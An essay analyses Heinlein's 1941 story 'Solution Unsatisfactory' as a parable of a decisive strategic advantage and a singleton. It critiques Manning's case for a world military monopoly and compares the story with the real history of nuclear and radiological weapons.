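# Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from AI

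## What happens in the story, and why is it compared with AI?

"Solution Unsatisfactory" is a science fiction story by the American writer Robert A. Heinlein, published in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in May 1941. In it the United States, still neutral in the Second World War, develops a radioactive dust against which nobody has a defence. The dust ends the war, and the American government then tries to stop any other country from ever using it. Millions of people die, and one man becomes military dictator of the world.

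The comparison with artificial intelligence rests on two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, which KatjaGrace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. A *singleton*, as Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with one decision-making body at the top. That body can prevent any threat to its own rule, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would count. Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly come about if a breakthrough in AI put one agency decisively ahead, because that agency could then use its lead to stop others from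 catching up. In Heinlein's story, a different technology gives one government something very like a decisive strategic advantage, and the government tries to build a singleton before the advantage runs out.

Most of the plot takes place between those two steps. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, since it may require safety from existing and future attacks. From the first day, the dust lets the United States destroy any city it likes, but it does nothing to protect American cities.

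### From "Foreign Policy" to "Solution Unsatisfactory"

Otto Hahn split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists were talking publicly about chain reactions. The historian Wellerstein (2014) points out in *Death dust, 1941* that by the early 1940s, atomic power and atomic bombs had become a stock subject for science journalists and science fiction writers. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had spent half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia University. Heinlein's friend Robert Cornog worked on particle accelerators at Berkeley.

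On 12 November 1940 Campbell wrote to Heinlein suggesting a story about radioactive dust. Bill Higgins summarizes the proposed plot from their correspondence in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Dust makes Berlin, Munich and Rome uninhabitable in 1944. Germany develops its own dust and attacks British cities, then loses the war after a second dusting. In the depression that follows, Communists dust the seats of government in Britain and other countries, the attacks spread to the United States and the Soviet Union, and by 1947 nobody can safely live in a big city. Campbell wanted to know what the world would look like in 1977.

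Heinlein found this hard to turn into a story. In a letter of 1 December he mentioned H. G. Wells's idea of a world authority for aviation as a way to police supplies of uranium 235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. On 24 December he submitted "Foreign Policy", explaining that he had turned the original idea "upside down, inside out" and shortened its time span so that one small group of characters would have to deal with the dust as best they could. In his version, unlike Campbell's outline, somebody gets control of the weapon, and that control is itself the problem. The Heinlein Archives' *Solution Unsatisfactory* file holds the typescript under its first title, with Heinlein's notes and two newspaper clippings.

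Campbell gave the story its published title. He told Heinlein on 2 January 1941 that the story was weak because its solution was "palpably synthetic and unsatisfactory", but that the right blurb could make this its greatest strength. He accepted the story five days later and printed a note after it asking readers whether they could do better. Heinlein came to agree with the title. He wrote in a foreword some forty years later (reprinted in Baen's *Solution Unsatisfactory*) that the best he could say for the story was that the solution was still unsatisfactory and the dangers were greater than ever.

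Heinlein published "Solution Unsatisfactory" in the May 1941 issue of *Astounding* under the pseudonym Anson MacDonald. Anson was his middle name, and according to The Heinlein Society's *Robert A. Heinlein, his works*, Campbell picked the surname because he liked all things Scottish. Heinlein was using his own name in the magazine for stories that shared an imagined future, the "Future History". In *Sympathy for the Devil*, a critical study of "Solution Unsatisfactory", Panshin explains that Heinlein kept MacDonald for stories that did not fit. The May issue included a chart of the Future History. It also carried "Universe", a Heinlein story about a starship whose passengers have forgotten where they are going. Readers voted "Universe" the best story in the issue and "Solution Unsatisfactory" the second best.

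### The laboratory and the dead fish

The narrator is John DeFries, a former schoolteacher who runs Clyde Manning's campaign for Congress and becomes his secretary. Manning is a colonel and chemical warfare expert who retired from the army because of a bad heart. In 1943 the army's chief of staff persuades him to return and take over a secret nuclear laboratory in Maryland, and DeFries goes with him as his adjutant. The laboratory's main job is to build a uranium bomb. Its leading physicist, Ridpath, thinks he can make one but cannot promise that it will not explode as soon as somebody loads it.

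Estelle Karst, a physician and scientist at the same laboratory, wants nothing to do with bombs. She makes artificial radioactive materials for medicine, and she comes to Manning because she needs help from a spectroscopist named Obre. Her product is far more radioactive than she wants, and it decays at different rates in different samples. When Manning and DeFries visit her workshop, DeFries notices an odd box that washes radioactive dust out of the exhaust air. The dirty water drains into Chesapeake Bay, which explains a series of angry notes from the Bureau of Fisheries about dead fish.

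Manning asks whether the dust is lethal, and Karst says it is. After a long silence, Manning offers to let her have Obre if she widens her research to look for the most intense and longest-lasting materials as well as the mildest. Later in 1944, he and Ridpath judge that the uranium bomb doesn't yet have even a remote chance of working, so they give up on it and use its equipment for work on the dust.

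The dust kills without an explosion. Its unstable atoms give off radiation as they break down, and the radiation destroys the tissue of anyone who breathes in the dust or stays near it. Each kind of radioactive atom has a *half-life*, the time in which its radiation falls to half its starting strength. If the half-life is T, the fraction of the radiation that remains after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), which is a quarter after two half-lives and about a thousandth after ten. A dust with a half-life of thirty days (an invented figure, for illustration) would lose 99.9 per cent of its strength in about ten months. For the same number of atoms, a shorter half-life also means stronger radiation at first, because the atoms break down faster.

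Whoever makes the dust can choose roughly how long a place stays deadly, and later in the story the Americans use "one-year" dust in one operation and "two-year" dust in another. Nobody can shorten that time, because burning the powder or combining it with other chemicals leaves the nuclei of its atoms as radioactive as before. Protective suits help only people who never take them off to eat or drink. Delivering the dust takes no skill. A crew can drop it on the target from any sort of aircraft, and DeFries remarks that paper bags would have done almost as well as the fused canisters.

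Just before Christmas 1944, DeFries puts the stock at nearly 10,000 units. One unit is enough to kill a thousand people at normal dispersion, so the stock could kill about ten million. Manning has moved from research to manufacture on his own authority and, as far as DeFries knows, has not specifically reported this to the War Department.

DeFries is Manning's loyal subordinate, and Panshin argues that readers should not trust him. DeFries opens his memoir by saying that Karst perfected the process in April 1943, yet he later describes her still asking for help with it in the snow, after the bomb research has run "well into 1944". Panshin reads this contradiction as a lie that shifts the blame onto Karst, but a mistake by Heinlein, who wrote the story in a few weeks, would explain it equally well.

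### Berlin

In January 1945 Manning gets thirty minutes alone with the President, who is fictional and unnamed, but stays for two and a half hours. They agree to give Britain a supply of the dust but not the method of making it, and in return the United States will dictate the terms of peace. DeFries flies to Britain with the whole cargo and keeps it in an underground hangar for a little over a week.

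The President spends that week trying, without success, to make Germany give in through the threat alone. He holds two television conferences in German with the new Fuehrer (Heinlein never explains what became of Hitler) and broadcasts three times to the peoples at war. American officials fly the German ambassador over the western prairie to watch the dust kill a herd of steers. British bombers drop three sets of leaflets, the first with an offer of lenient terms, the second with photographs of the dying steers, and the third with a plain warning to get out of the cities and stay out.

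Thirteen bombers then cross Berlin at night from different directions, with foreign military observers aboard to see how little dust it takes. Two British pilots film the result. On the first morning the streets look busy and almost normal, apart from too many car accidents. On the second day crowds are fleeing on foot, already dying. After a week everything in the city is dead, even the rats. The German government collapses in about a week, partly because the Fuehrer decided to visit Berlin the day after the raid to prove that the British were boasting.

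When DeFries gets back to Maryland, Manning tells him that Karst is dead. She had walked into the room where the staff packed the dust and taken off her armour.

### The Peace Proclamation and the Four-Days War

Ridpath estimates that, with the attack on Berlin as a hint, any modern radiation laboratory could make its own dust in quantity within ninety days. The cabinet argues for days about what to do, and Manning wins the argument. On 22 February 1945 the President, without consulting Congress, sends his Peace Proclamation to every government in the world. It says that all nations must disarm at once and, within a week, deliver every aircraft able to cross the Atlantic to a stretch of prairie near Fort Riley, Kansas, and smaller aircraft to sites in Wales and near Shanghai. The United States will treat refusal as an act of war.

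Britain already knows what the dust can do, and complies. Japan gives way while an American fleet carrying enough dust for Japan's six biggest cities is halfway to Kobe. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's renamed Soviet Union, agrees readily and then asks for a short delay, claiming a shortage of aviation fuel. When its bombers finally reach Fort Riley, Manning's pilot notices that they are preparing to land the wrong way for the wind. Instead of landing, they fly low over the parked aircraft and release dust of their own.

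The Four-Days War follows, within weeks of the United States gaining its supposedly irresistible lead. More than 800,000 people die in Manhattan alone, even though a false rumour of plague, which DeFries suspects Manning of starting, has half emptied New York. The Americans dust Vladivostok, Irkutsk and Moscow. DeFries says his side should have lost. A navigator's mistake helps save it, when a crew bound for Moscow dusts the city of Ryazan instead and knocks out the only plant in the Eurasian Union that is making the weapon.

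### The Patrol and the coup

American forces now spread through the Eurasian Union, using the radioactive dust on aircraft factories, radiation laboratories and uranium deposits. New treaties make the United States responsible for world peace, and Congress sets up a Commission of World Safety whose members serve for life. Manning becomes its leading commissioner and oversees the Peace Patrol, an international corps of pilots with sole control of the dust and the aircraft that can deliver it. In Bostrom's terms, the Commission is meant to have the first power of a singleton, the ability to stop any threat to its own supremacy. It does not claim the second, control over matters such as taxes and borders, because the President wants it only to prevent war. But with the dust, it could plainly dictate those matters if it chose to.

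DeFries believes the plan for the Patrol might have worked if Manning had had twenty uninterrupted years, but he gets only about six. The President wins re-election, but party politics force him to accept a running mate who has opposed the Commission from the start. He twice uses his veto to stop Congress from abolishing the arrangement, and dies in a plane crash on 17 February 1951.

Two days later the new President summons Manning. Before leaving, Manning takes sealed orders from his safe and gives them to DeFries to carry out, so he has evidently planned for this. DeFries is not in the room for the meeting and reconstructs what happens there. The President demands Manning's resignation, and Manning replies that his appointment is for life. The President puts him under arrest. Manning walks to the window and tells him to look up. Six Patrol bombers are circling over the Capitol. None of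 the pilots is American by birth, Manning says, and if the President confines him, nobody in the room will live out the day. Some trouble follows at Fort Benning, and the Patrol's Lisbon wing revolts, but the coup succeeds and Manning rules the world.

DeFries writes all this down while dying of radiation poisoning, which he blames mostly on the week he spent sitting on the canisters in Britain. He still believes Manning is wise and benevolent, but he does not know whether a man so hated can make the Patrol trustworthy or how long Manning's heart will last, and there is nobody to take Manning's place. DeFries ends by saying that he cannot be happy in a world where any man or group has the power of death over everybody else, and that neither he nor Manning likes anyone to have that kind of power.

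## Does the story's case for a world monopoly hold up?

In "Solution Unsatisfactory", Manning explains his reasoning to DeFries before the attack on Berlin and to the cabinet after it. Put together, his argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can defend against the dust. Only an airtight lead shield keeps it out, and Manning doubts that anyone will find a better defence this century.
2. The secret won't last. Uranium is common, and once physicists know that such a dust exists they will work out how to make it. Ridpath thinks a modern radiation laboratory would need six weeks to find a method and six more to make enough for major destruction.
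3. If several countries have the dust, somebody will use it. Manning compares the world to a room full of men with loaded .45 pistols. Nobody can leave, and each man stays alive only as long as all the others choose not to shoot.
4. A war fought with dust would go on until neither side had enough industry left to service aircraft or make more dust. By then about three-quarters of humanity would be dead.
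5. So the first country to have the dust must disarm all the others at once, while it still can.

Events in the story support the first two steps. No defence turns up. After the Four-Days War the Americans find an imprisoned physicist, Igor Rimski, who has independently developed the same process. DeFries says the Eurasian Union's physicists were almost as far along as Ridpath's team when the attack on Berlin gave them the hint they needed. Ridpath's ninety-day estimate assumes a laboratory starting from nothing, so the real warning time was shorter.

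But the ninety days begin with Berlin, and Manning chose to start them. He had told DeFries that the secret would be out if the United States ever used the dust, and a few weeks later he talked the President into using it. He did so because he thought somebody else would discover the process anyway, so the Americans had better get the upper hand first and keep it. Of the cabinet members DeFries quotes, only the secretary of labor objects. He says that if he had known about the dust in time, nobody would have used it on Berlin.

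The third step is the weakest. In the room of pistols, a man who shoots first gains only if he can kill everyone who might shoot back. Manning's own forecast suggests that he couldn't. An enemy dusts New York and Washington, but American planes and dust stored elsewhere survive, and their crews poison the enemy's cities. An enemy who expected that would have a good reason not to attack. Rubin (2011), in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 23*, recognises this as what people later called mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. He argues that it has proved a more satisfactory solution than a world dictatorship, though not a perfect one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is evidence against Manning's third step, even if some of it was luck.

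Manning answers this in only a few sentences. He agrees that using the dust against an armed enemy would be suicidal, but says that starting such a war takes no brains, only a very small group that wants power and has a few aircraft and some dust. Threats of retaliation work badly against people who have no cities to lose or whom nobody can identify. The case for a monopoly therefore depends heavily on how easy the dust is to make. If only a handful of large governments could produce it, deterrence would be a much more serious alternative.

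### The cabinet debate

One night before the attack on Berlin, Manning seriously considered recommending the execution of everyone who knew the process, himself included. By the next day he had dismissed the idea as panic, because somebody was certain to rediscover the process. He and the President instead confined everyone who understood it to the laboratory grounds.

After the attack on Berlin, Manning asks the cabinet to begin by grounding every aircraft in the world outside the US Army, including American airliners, because the dust is an inefficient weapon without aircraft. Army crews would take over flights that people depend on to stay alive, as in parts of Alaska. The secretary of commerce protests that this violates civil rights. Manning replies that killing a man also violates his civil rights, and that the cabinet can either die with everything constitutional or do what is necessary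 and sort out the law later. This argument is strong only for someone who already believes the alternative is death.

The secretary of state would rather keep the dust secret and let other countries look after themselves, which he thinks is the only policy that fits American traditions. Manning says he wishes they could, but the experts think only rigid policing can keep the secret, and German researchers had been close behind. He asks the secretary to imagine Germany with its own dust a year later. If step 2 is right, Manning's answer is good, because isolation does not slow foreign laboratories.

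The secretary of the navy points out that people had also expected poison gas, tanks, aeroplanes and even firearms to make war impossible. Manning compares him to the businessmen of Pompeii explaining away a warning about Vesuvius. Manning has a fair point, since past false alarms don't show that the next one is false, and he can name a relevant difference, which is that there is no defence against the dust. But Manning, though afraid of the dust, also expects it to end war as long as Americans hold it, and past hopes of that kind have a poor record. H. Bruce Franklin, in a 1988 book that Kirkus Reviews found heavy-handed, traced an American habit of imagining superweapons that would end war. The inventor Robert Fulton, for example, hoped that his submarine and torpedo would save humanity from naval power.

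The secretary of labor makes the most serious counter-proposal. He agrees that the world needs some control over the dust, but he gets Manning to admit that his own plan is a military dictatorship imposed by force on everyone. The secretary would instead use the American lead to call a conference, write a democratic world constitution and give the dust to the new government. When somebody mutters about the League of Nations, he answers that the League failed because it had no power to enforce its decisions, and that the new government would have plenty.

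Manning's reply rests partly on contempt for other peoples. He says that four hundred million Chinese have no more concept of voting than a flea and that Indians are not much better. He calls Africa "only semicivilized" and complains that Latin Americans don't understand the Bill of Rights as people in the United States do. *"Starry-eyed internationalists" versus the Social Darwinists* (McGiveron, 1999), a sympathetic essay on world government in Heinlein's fiction, makes the speech sound much kinder than it is by summarising it as a judgment that hatred and a lack of education still stand in the way.

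A more limited argument can be made without Manning's contempt for foreigners. Europeans coming out of years of war might well want revenge, as he also says, and a constitutional convention would probably take much longer than ninety days. But Manning doesn't mention the shortage of time when he argues against the secretary of labor's proposal, and he misdescribes it by claiming that it would arm the whole world, when the secretary wants a single body to hold the dust. His low opinion of foreigners also fits badly with his later plans for the Peace Patrol, whose schools are to take young people of any race or nationality.

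DeFries doesn't give the secretary a fair hearing either. He reports Manning's speeches at length but cuts off the secretary's answer, saying there was quite a lot more of the same. The President lets Manning make the argument and then coaxes the doubters himself. He decides not to ask Congress, reasoning that enemy planes would arrive before every senator had finished talking.

### The ultimatum and the war

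*Preventive action* means using force or threats now to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. The Peace Proclamation is preventive action against the whole world, and the Eurasian Union responds with an attack. DeFries thinks the attack vindicates the Proclamation. He says the deadline forced the enemy to move before it was ready, and that there would be no United States if the President had waited to fight it out with Congress.

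The same events also fit a less flattering account. The Eurasian Union has only one plant making the dust. The United States has just killed the population of Berlin, and now gives the Union's leaders a week to hand over every aircraft that could reach America. If they comply, they lose the means of delivering their dust while the Americans keep theirs. If they want to resist, they have to do it before they give up the aircraft. A deadline like this can push a government that might have waited into attacking.

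Nobody in the story knows what the Eurasian Union would have done if it had not been threatened. DeFries admits that Western governments had learned very little about its rulers since Stalin's death, which the story places in 1941. The attack proves that a rival already had the dust and would use it under threat. For step 3, Manning needs to show that a rival would have used it without being threatened, and the war is weak evidence for that.

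His disarmament plan even gave the attackers an excuse to fly their bombers to America, since it required them to go to Kansas. The Americans also arranged for fuel to be sent from England for the trip.

The American victory is not much evidence for the plan either, because it depended on luck. The crew that dusted Ryazan by mistake destroyed the only enemy supply, and DeFries says that mistake made the later pacification possible. He also imagines that an enemy crew that lost its way could have hit Ridpath's laboratory, which was only forty-five miles from Washington.

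With the rival supply gone, the Americans have a real monopoly and some means of guarding it. Ridpath's staff improve a radiation detector called the "weasel". It is based on the electroscope, an instrument that loses its electric charge faster near radiation. A grid of weasels can find any important mass of uranium almost as easily as a direction-finder locates a radio station. The Americans also pay informers well, in the Eurasian Union and elsewhere. The Commission of World Safety later takes charge of the world's aircraft and all radioactive materials.

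Keeping the monopoly requires large sacrifices. In 1951, six years after the war, Manning and the chairman of a congressional committee still cannot agree on how to bring back commercial airlines. Panshin also doubts that the policing could work for long, because a thinly spread force of patrolmen would have to look for hidden laboratories everywhere in the world at once.

### The custody problem

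Even a perfect detector would not solve the *custody problem* of whom people can trust with a monopoly of force that nobody outside can check. Manning and the President trust the United States with it only for the time being. DeFries considers the current President good and the current Congress adequate, but he remembers the Mexican War and expects worse Presidents and Congresses. The President believes American democracy would not survive the temptation of an empire. He rules out using the dust to protect American investments abroad or to force trade agreements.

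The two men start with the peace treaties, in which the United States also guarantees Britain, Germany and the Eurasian Union against its own misuse of power. They rush the treaties through while everyone is still relieved that the war is over, hoping to bind future American governments irrevocably to a benevolent policy.

The Commission is supposed to keep the policy out of politics. Its members serve for life, like Supreme Court justices, and swear to preserve world peace, whereas other American officials swear loyalty to the Constitution. Congress nearly refuses to accept this oath. Commissioners may come from any country, but at first only three are foreigners: a Swiss history professor, the director of the Red Cross, and Rimski.

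The Patrol begins with American army and navy pilots. Investigators search their records and psychologists test them, but DeFries says the tests weren't good enough. Each man must also pass separate interviews with Manning and the President, whose ability to spot a fraud Manning trusts more than any test. In the long run, schools will train cadets from every country. Patrolmen will guard every country except their own and will not go home during their service. DeFries compares them to the Janissaries, Ottoman soldiers whom the state took from Christian families as boys and trained to serve the sultan. The comparison is unfortunate because the Janissaries grew strong enough to depose sultans.

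Each of these measures moves control of the dust further from voters and relies more on the good character of the people inside the institution. Manning has a nagging feeling that the task is too much for human nature. DeFries says that only the patrolmen's characters, and their watch over one another, protect humanity from disaster.

Somebody also has to protect the plan from ordinary politics for the twenty years DeFries thinks it needs, and after the election its only protection is the President's veto. When Manning sees how weak the President's position has become, he tries to finish the essential work by the end of 1952, but he runs out of time nearly two years before then. Treaties and statutes can require later governments to leave the dust alone, but if one of them refuses, only the people who hold the dust can stop it.

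This is the choice Manning faces when the new President demands his resignation. The President has a reasonable constitutional point, that no official in the United States should stand above its elected government. But a senator who has led a campaign to use the Patrol to recover expropriated property in South America and Rhodesia is in the room with him. If Manning gives way, the Patrol may become the imperial weapon he and the old President feared. If he refuses, he has to threaten the government with the force he was supposed to keep out of politics. The rule that pilots never guard their own country was supposed to make them impartial, but it now lets him point out that none of the men overhead is American by birth.

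The coup keeps the senator from controlling the Patrol, but afterward the Patrol can no longer claim to be more than Manning's private army. The treaties protected other countries, at least on paper, against American misuse of the dust, but nothing protects them against misuse by Manning. As Panshin notes, the Commission loses its authority once Manning rules alone, so it is no longer clear whom the pilots serve. Panshin suspects that the revolt in Lisbon means the force is already disintegrating.

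### Campbell's challenge and the critics

In his note at the end of the story, Campbell considers Manning's successors. Manning grew up in a democracy and trained in a democratic country's army. Later commissioners would presumably rise through the Patrol, after a lifetime of what Campbell calls "military absolutism". He says such a system demands more than normal perfection and cannot distinguish a human failing from deliberate treason. So even if Manning is as wise as DeFries believes, the institution he leaves behind may produce rulers who are nothing like him.

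Campbell also generalizes the problem, asking how anyone could control any "irresistible weapon" that small groups can easily copy. He argues that only minute policing of everyone's private life could keep such a weapon from getting loose. Better government would not remove the danger, because every government will seem a tyranny to somebody, and to the power-mad even having no government seems like one. The only complete solution he knew of in science fiction was in E. E. Smith's stories, where an all-powerful Galactic Patrol stays honest because superhuman aliens, the Arisians, watch over it. He asks his readers for something better than Manning's plan that works without the aliens.

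Campbell's conditions are harsher than the ones Manning put to the cabinet, where the main fear was a rival power. Deterrence might hold back the Eurasian Union, but it would be much less useful against what Campbell calls "every little knot of crackpots with a mission". His conditions also come close to ruling out any solution, because an authority able to find every such group would need to monitor everyone, and people would then have to trust it as much as they now have to trust whoever holds the dust.

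Later critics disagree about whether Heinlein wanted readers to accept Manning's case. Groff Conklin, who reprinted the story in a 1946 anthology under pressure from his publisher, warned readers about it in his introduction. By Panshin's account, he thought its power politics dangerous and didn't want to help it come true. In *The Triumph of Prophecy*, Berger (1976) says Heinlein was willing to accept a world military dictatorship as a necessary evil. Berger contrasts this with "The Long Watch", Heinlein's 1949 story in which a junior officer gives his life to stop soldiers on the Moon from setting up such a dictatorship.

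Berger complains more broadly that science fiction writers after Hiroshima mostly treated the bomb as a technical puzzle about defence and neglected the political work of keeping the peace. The same complaint fits most of the cabinet debate. Of the members DeFries quotes, only the secretary of labor proposes talking to other governments, and he loses the argument.

McGiveron is more favourable. He finds "an enlightened and benevolent pragmatism" in the story and credits Heinlein with seeing, in 1941, that the United States itself could be a threat to peace. He thinks Manning's rule might be better than dozens of competing countries with unstoppable weapons. It might, but only if those countries would have used them, which is the same doubtful third step that Manning's argument needs. McGiveron also follows the idea into *Space Cadet*, Heinlein's 1948 novel, in which an international Patrol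 has kept the peace for many decades. Heinlein never explains how the Patrol stays honest. One of its officers says that the world could have ended up with an almost unbreakable tyranny, but the human race got "a couple of lucky breaks".

Panshin argues that every event in the story helps Manning rise to power. Manning creates the weapon, insists on using it, calls for a dictatorship and plans the seizure of power, while DeFries makes excuses for him. Panshin doesn't believe Heinlein approved of such a man. Panshin has good evidence of Manning's planning, including the sealed orders in the safe, but a schemer would hardly tell the whole cabinet that he was proposing a military dictatorship, or wait six years to take power. DeFries's main defence is that a would-be dictator would not have helped get Congress out of Washington before the attack, as Manning did. But leaving also gave Congress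 less chance to interfere with the ultimatum.

Doubts about DeFries weaken his portrait of Manning more than they weaken the five steps, which readers can judge for themselves. These doubts matter a great deal for the custody problem, because nobody outside the Patrol could tell whether Manning was an honest guardian or an ambitious one. Either could have made the same speeches, held the same office for life and sent the same six bombers over the Capitol.

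## How much of the nuclear age did the story foresee?

Later events gave Manning's argument more authority. In February 1946, six months after the atomic bombs fell on Japan, Conklin's anthology opened with "Solution Unsatisfactory", and Campbell's preface called the story "uncannily accurate prophecy". Heinlein got some striking things right, but most of them concern how the weapon arrives, while Manning's case depends on what happens afterwards.

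| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| A secret army laboratory is trying to build a uranium bomb in 1943 | The army's Manhattan Project began in 1942 and opened its Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 |
| The bomb looks hopeless, so the laboratory makes dust | The bomb worked in July 1945, and no country has ever deployed dust |
| The Soviet Union and (officially) the United States stay out of the war | Both were fighting by December 1941 |
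| Dust kills Berlin early in 1945, and Germany gives up | Ordinary armies beat Germany in May 1945; atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and Japan surrendered |
| Britain gets a supply of the weapon but not the method | Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946 |
| Germany is close behind | Germany gave up on a full-scale bomb project in 1942 |
| A rival has the weapon within weeks | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
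| The United States disarms the world by ultimatum | It proposed international control, and did not threaten war when the Soviet Union refused |

Some of the story's correct predictions are weaker than they look. In the story, the government swears every atomic researcher in the country to silence in the summer of 1940. Heinlein was writing that December, so this was an exaggerated guess about the recent past. According to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940, mainly to control papers on uranium fission, and the National Research Council set one up that spring.

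Admirers also credit Heinlein with foreseeing the refugee scientists, but Astounding (1941) has only one clear case, an unnamed assistant to Hahn who flees a pogrom and brings the news of fission to America. Manning's own staff come from American universities, apart from a couple of men on loan from Britain. Campbell made the point much better two months later in a magazine article, where he argued that Hitler and Mussolini had driven most of the world's best theoretical physicists to the United States.

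With Karst's suicide, Heinlein made a better guess about how some of the scientists would feel. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project, collected about seventy signatures on a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms. Heinlein did not foresee such organised protest. His fictional leaders warn Germany repeatedly before attacking, whereas the real American government rejected a demonstration and told nobody in Hiroshima about the atomic bomb beforehand.

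### The German project and the Soviet bomb

Manning tells the cabinet that the Germans were "close on our heels". The Manhattan Project's scientists believed much the same about the real Germans, but they were wrong. By June 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and would need materials and workers that the arms industry could not spare. German physicists continued a small reactor project but never achieved a chain reaction. Heinlein foresaw the fear, but in his story it is correct, which makes Manning's urgency look more reasonable than the real scientists' urgency turned out to be.

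His guess that uranium was too common to monopolise was better. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, spent much of the war trying to buy up the world's supply. He thought the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own and might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

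Groves greatly overestimated how long a rival would need to catch up, and Manning's estimate of ninety days was far too short. The Soviet Union also had help that the rivals in the story do not need. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave it detailed designs.

The ninety days are wrong mainly because Heinlein made his weapon so easy to produce. One laboratory in Maryland makes enough dust to kill millions of people. The actual bomb, as Wellerstein notes in a discussion below his article, took the labour of nearly 1 per cent of American civilian workers. For a long time, only a few governments can build a weapon that needs an industry of that size, and their own cities are vulnerable to retaliation.

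### Radioactive dust outside fiction

Heinlein was not alone in expecting radioactive dust before atomic bombs. In May 1941, the cover date of the magazine issue that carried his story, a National Academy of Sciences committee listed three possible military uses of fission. The first was radioactive material that aircraft could scatter over enemy territory. The committee thought this might be the quickest to develop, though not before 1943. The second was engines for submarines and other ships, and the third was explosive bombs, which the committee hardly expected before 1945.

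*Death Dust*, a history of government radiological weapons programmes by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, notes how closely the fiction matched the secret advice. The basic physics was public, so the similarity could have arisen without a leak in either direction.

Campbell's article, "Is Death Dust America's Secret Weapon?", came out that July in *PIC*, an entertainment magazine from the same publisher as *Astounding*. Wellerstein finds it a mixture of good guesses and confusion. Campbell correctly named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as Americans trying to harness atomic energy. But he put Niels Bohr at Princeton when Bohr was in occupied Denmark, and he imagined "synthetic radium powders" when the real danger would come from *fission products*, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split. Wellerstein has found no sign that any official noticed the article.

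By 1943 the Manhattan Project's own advisers were studying radioactive material as a weapon. In a covering memorandum to Groves dated 30 October, Conant, Compton and Urey (1943) asked for a decision on further work so that the country could use such materials or defend itself against them. Their summary report, *Use of Radioactive Material as a Military Weapon*, resembles DeFries's narration in places. It says that a millionth of a gram inside the body could kill, that no treatment exists, and that nobody knows how to clean open ground. It also says that a fine enough powder would get through a standard gas mask and would fog photographic film, which is how DeFries discovers that he is dying.

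The quantities, however, are very different from Heinlein's. According to the report, American plants would produce material as radioactive as a ton of radium every four days. Spread evenly over two square miles of open country, that amount would kill a person who stayed for a week. Berlin covers about 340 square miles, so dusting all of it to this level would take 170 batches, or 680 days of production, and the early batches would decay in the meantime. A dose that killed in one day would need five to ten times as much. The report says an attack on a city would require extremely high concentrations because buildings would also shield people.

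Breathing radioactive dust is far deadlier than standing on it, and Heinlein's dust kills largely through the lungs. But the report also warns that a cloud of such fine powder would behave like a gas and disperse within minutes. Heinlein was not attempting a sober estimate. In a letter of 17 December 1940, he told Campbell that he had taken the weapon's simplicity and "played it for all it is worth", and that the result was "a pleasant little nightmare".

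Compton and Urey thought Germany might use radioactive material against Allied forces as early as the autumn of 1943, though Conant apparently disagreed. American and British planners took precautions against such an attack before the Normandy landings, according to Potter and colleagues, but none came.

People continued to discuss the idea after the war. Time's *Death Sand* quotes the Smyth report's warning that one day's fission products from a large reactor might make "a large area uninhabitable". It then reports that the physicist Louis Ridenour wondered why officials had hardly mentioned the subject since. He thought that either such poisons did not work or governments were keeping quiet because they worked too well.

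The United States did have a secret radiological weapons programme. A Department of Defense report lists tests of radiological munitions at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah from 1949 to 1952. Some of the munitions were cluster bombs packed with radioactive material. Documents described in Deseret News' *Did Dugway Conduct Over 600 Radiation Tests* show that the army wanted to be able to contaminate enemy cities as well as battlefields.

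The programme ended for several reasons. In *Death Dust*, an interview about their research, three of the historians told Kaplan that one reason was the choice of tantalum-182 as the radioactive ingredient. The army had no plant of its own to produce it, and the government gave priority to making plutonium for bombs. Tantalum-182 also has a half-life of about 115 days, so a stockpile loses about 89 per cent of its radioactivity in a year and needs constant replacement. A longer-lived material would keep better but radiate less strongly. In the story, Manning's laboratory never seems to face this problem.

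Radioactive dust also had to compete with more effective weapons. Potter and colleagues say its supporters never found a convincing military mission for it, and chemical and nuclear weapons got the funding. King (2021) notes that the scientists who studied radiological warfare often also worked on the bomb, so they knew the alternative well. American intelligence missed a Soviet programme that ran for about a decade from 1947, so supporters couldn't cite it as a reason to spend more. The Soviet Union tested prototypes but also dropped the idea, as did Iraq in the 1980s.

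### Did Heinlein predict mutual assured destruction?

Rubin and other readers say that Heinlein foresaw the nuclear age, and they are right that Manning sees how a country could lose its cities and still strike back. Strategists later called this ability a *second-strike capability*, and deterrence depends on it.

Manning, though, expects the second strike to happen and the exchange to continue until most of humanity is dead. He never considers that leaders who foresee this might stay at peace for decades to avoid it. DeFries states the conclusion: "There could not be coequals in the possession of this weapon."

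The economist Jacob Viner drew the opposite conclusion in September 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, he argued at a conference in Chicago that once other countries had the bomb too, the certainty of retaliation would make it a deterrent to war. Heinlein foresaw the mutual vulnerability five years earlier, but he did not predict the stalemate that followed from it.

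### What America did with its monopoly

The Academy's committee predicted in 1941 that the first nation to control the chain reaction would have a growing advantage. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, thought that a continued American lead would greatly improve the chances of world peace. In January 1946 he went much further, writing that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy a rival's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Groves held the closest real equivalent of Manning's job, and the policy he described is very close to Manning's.

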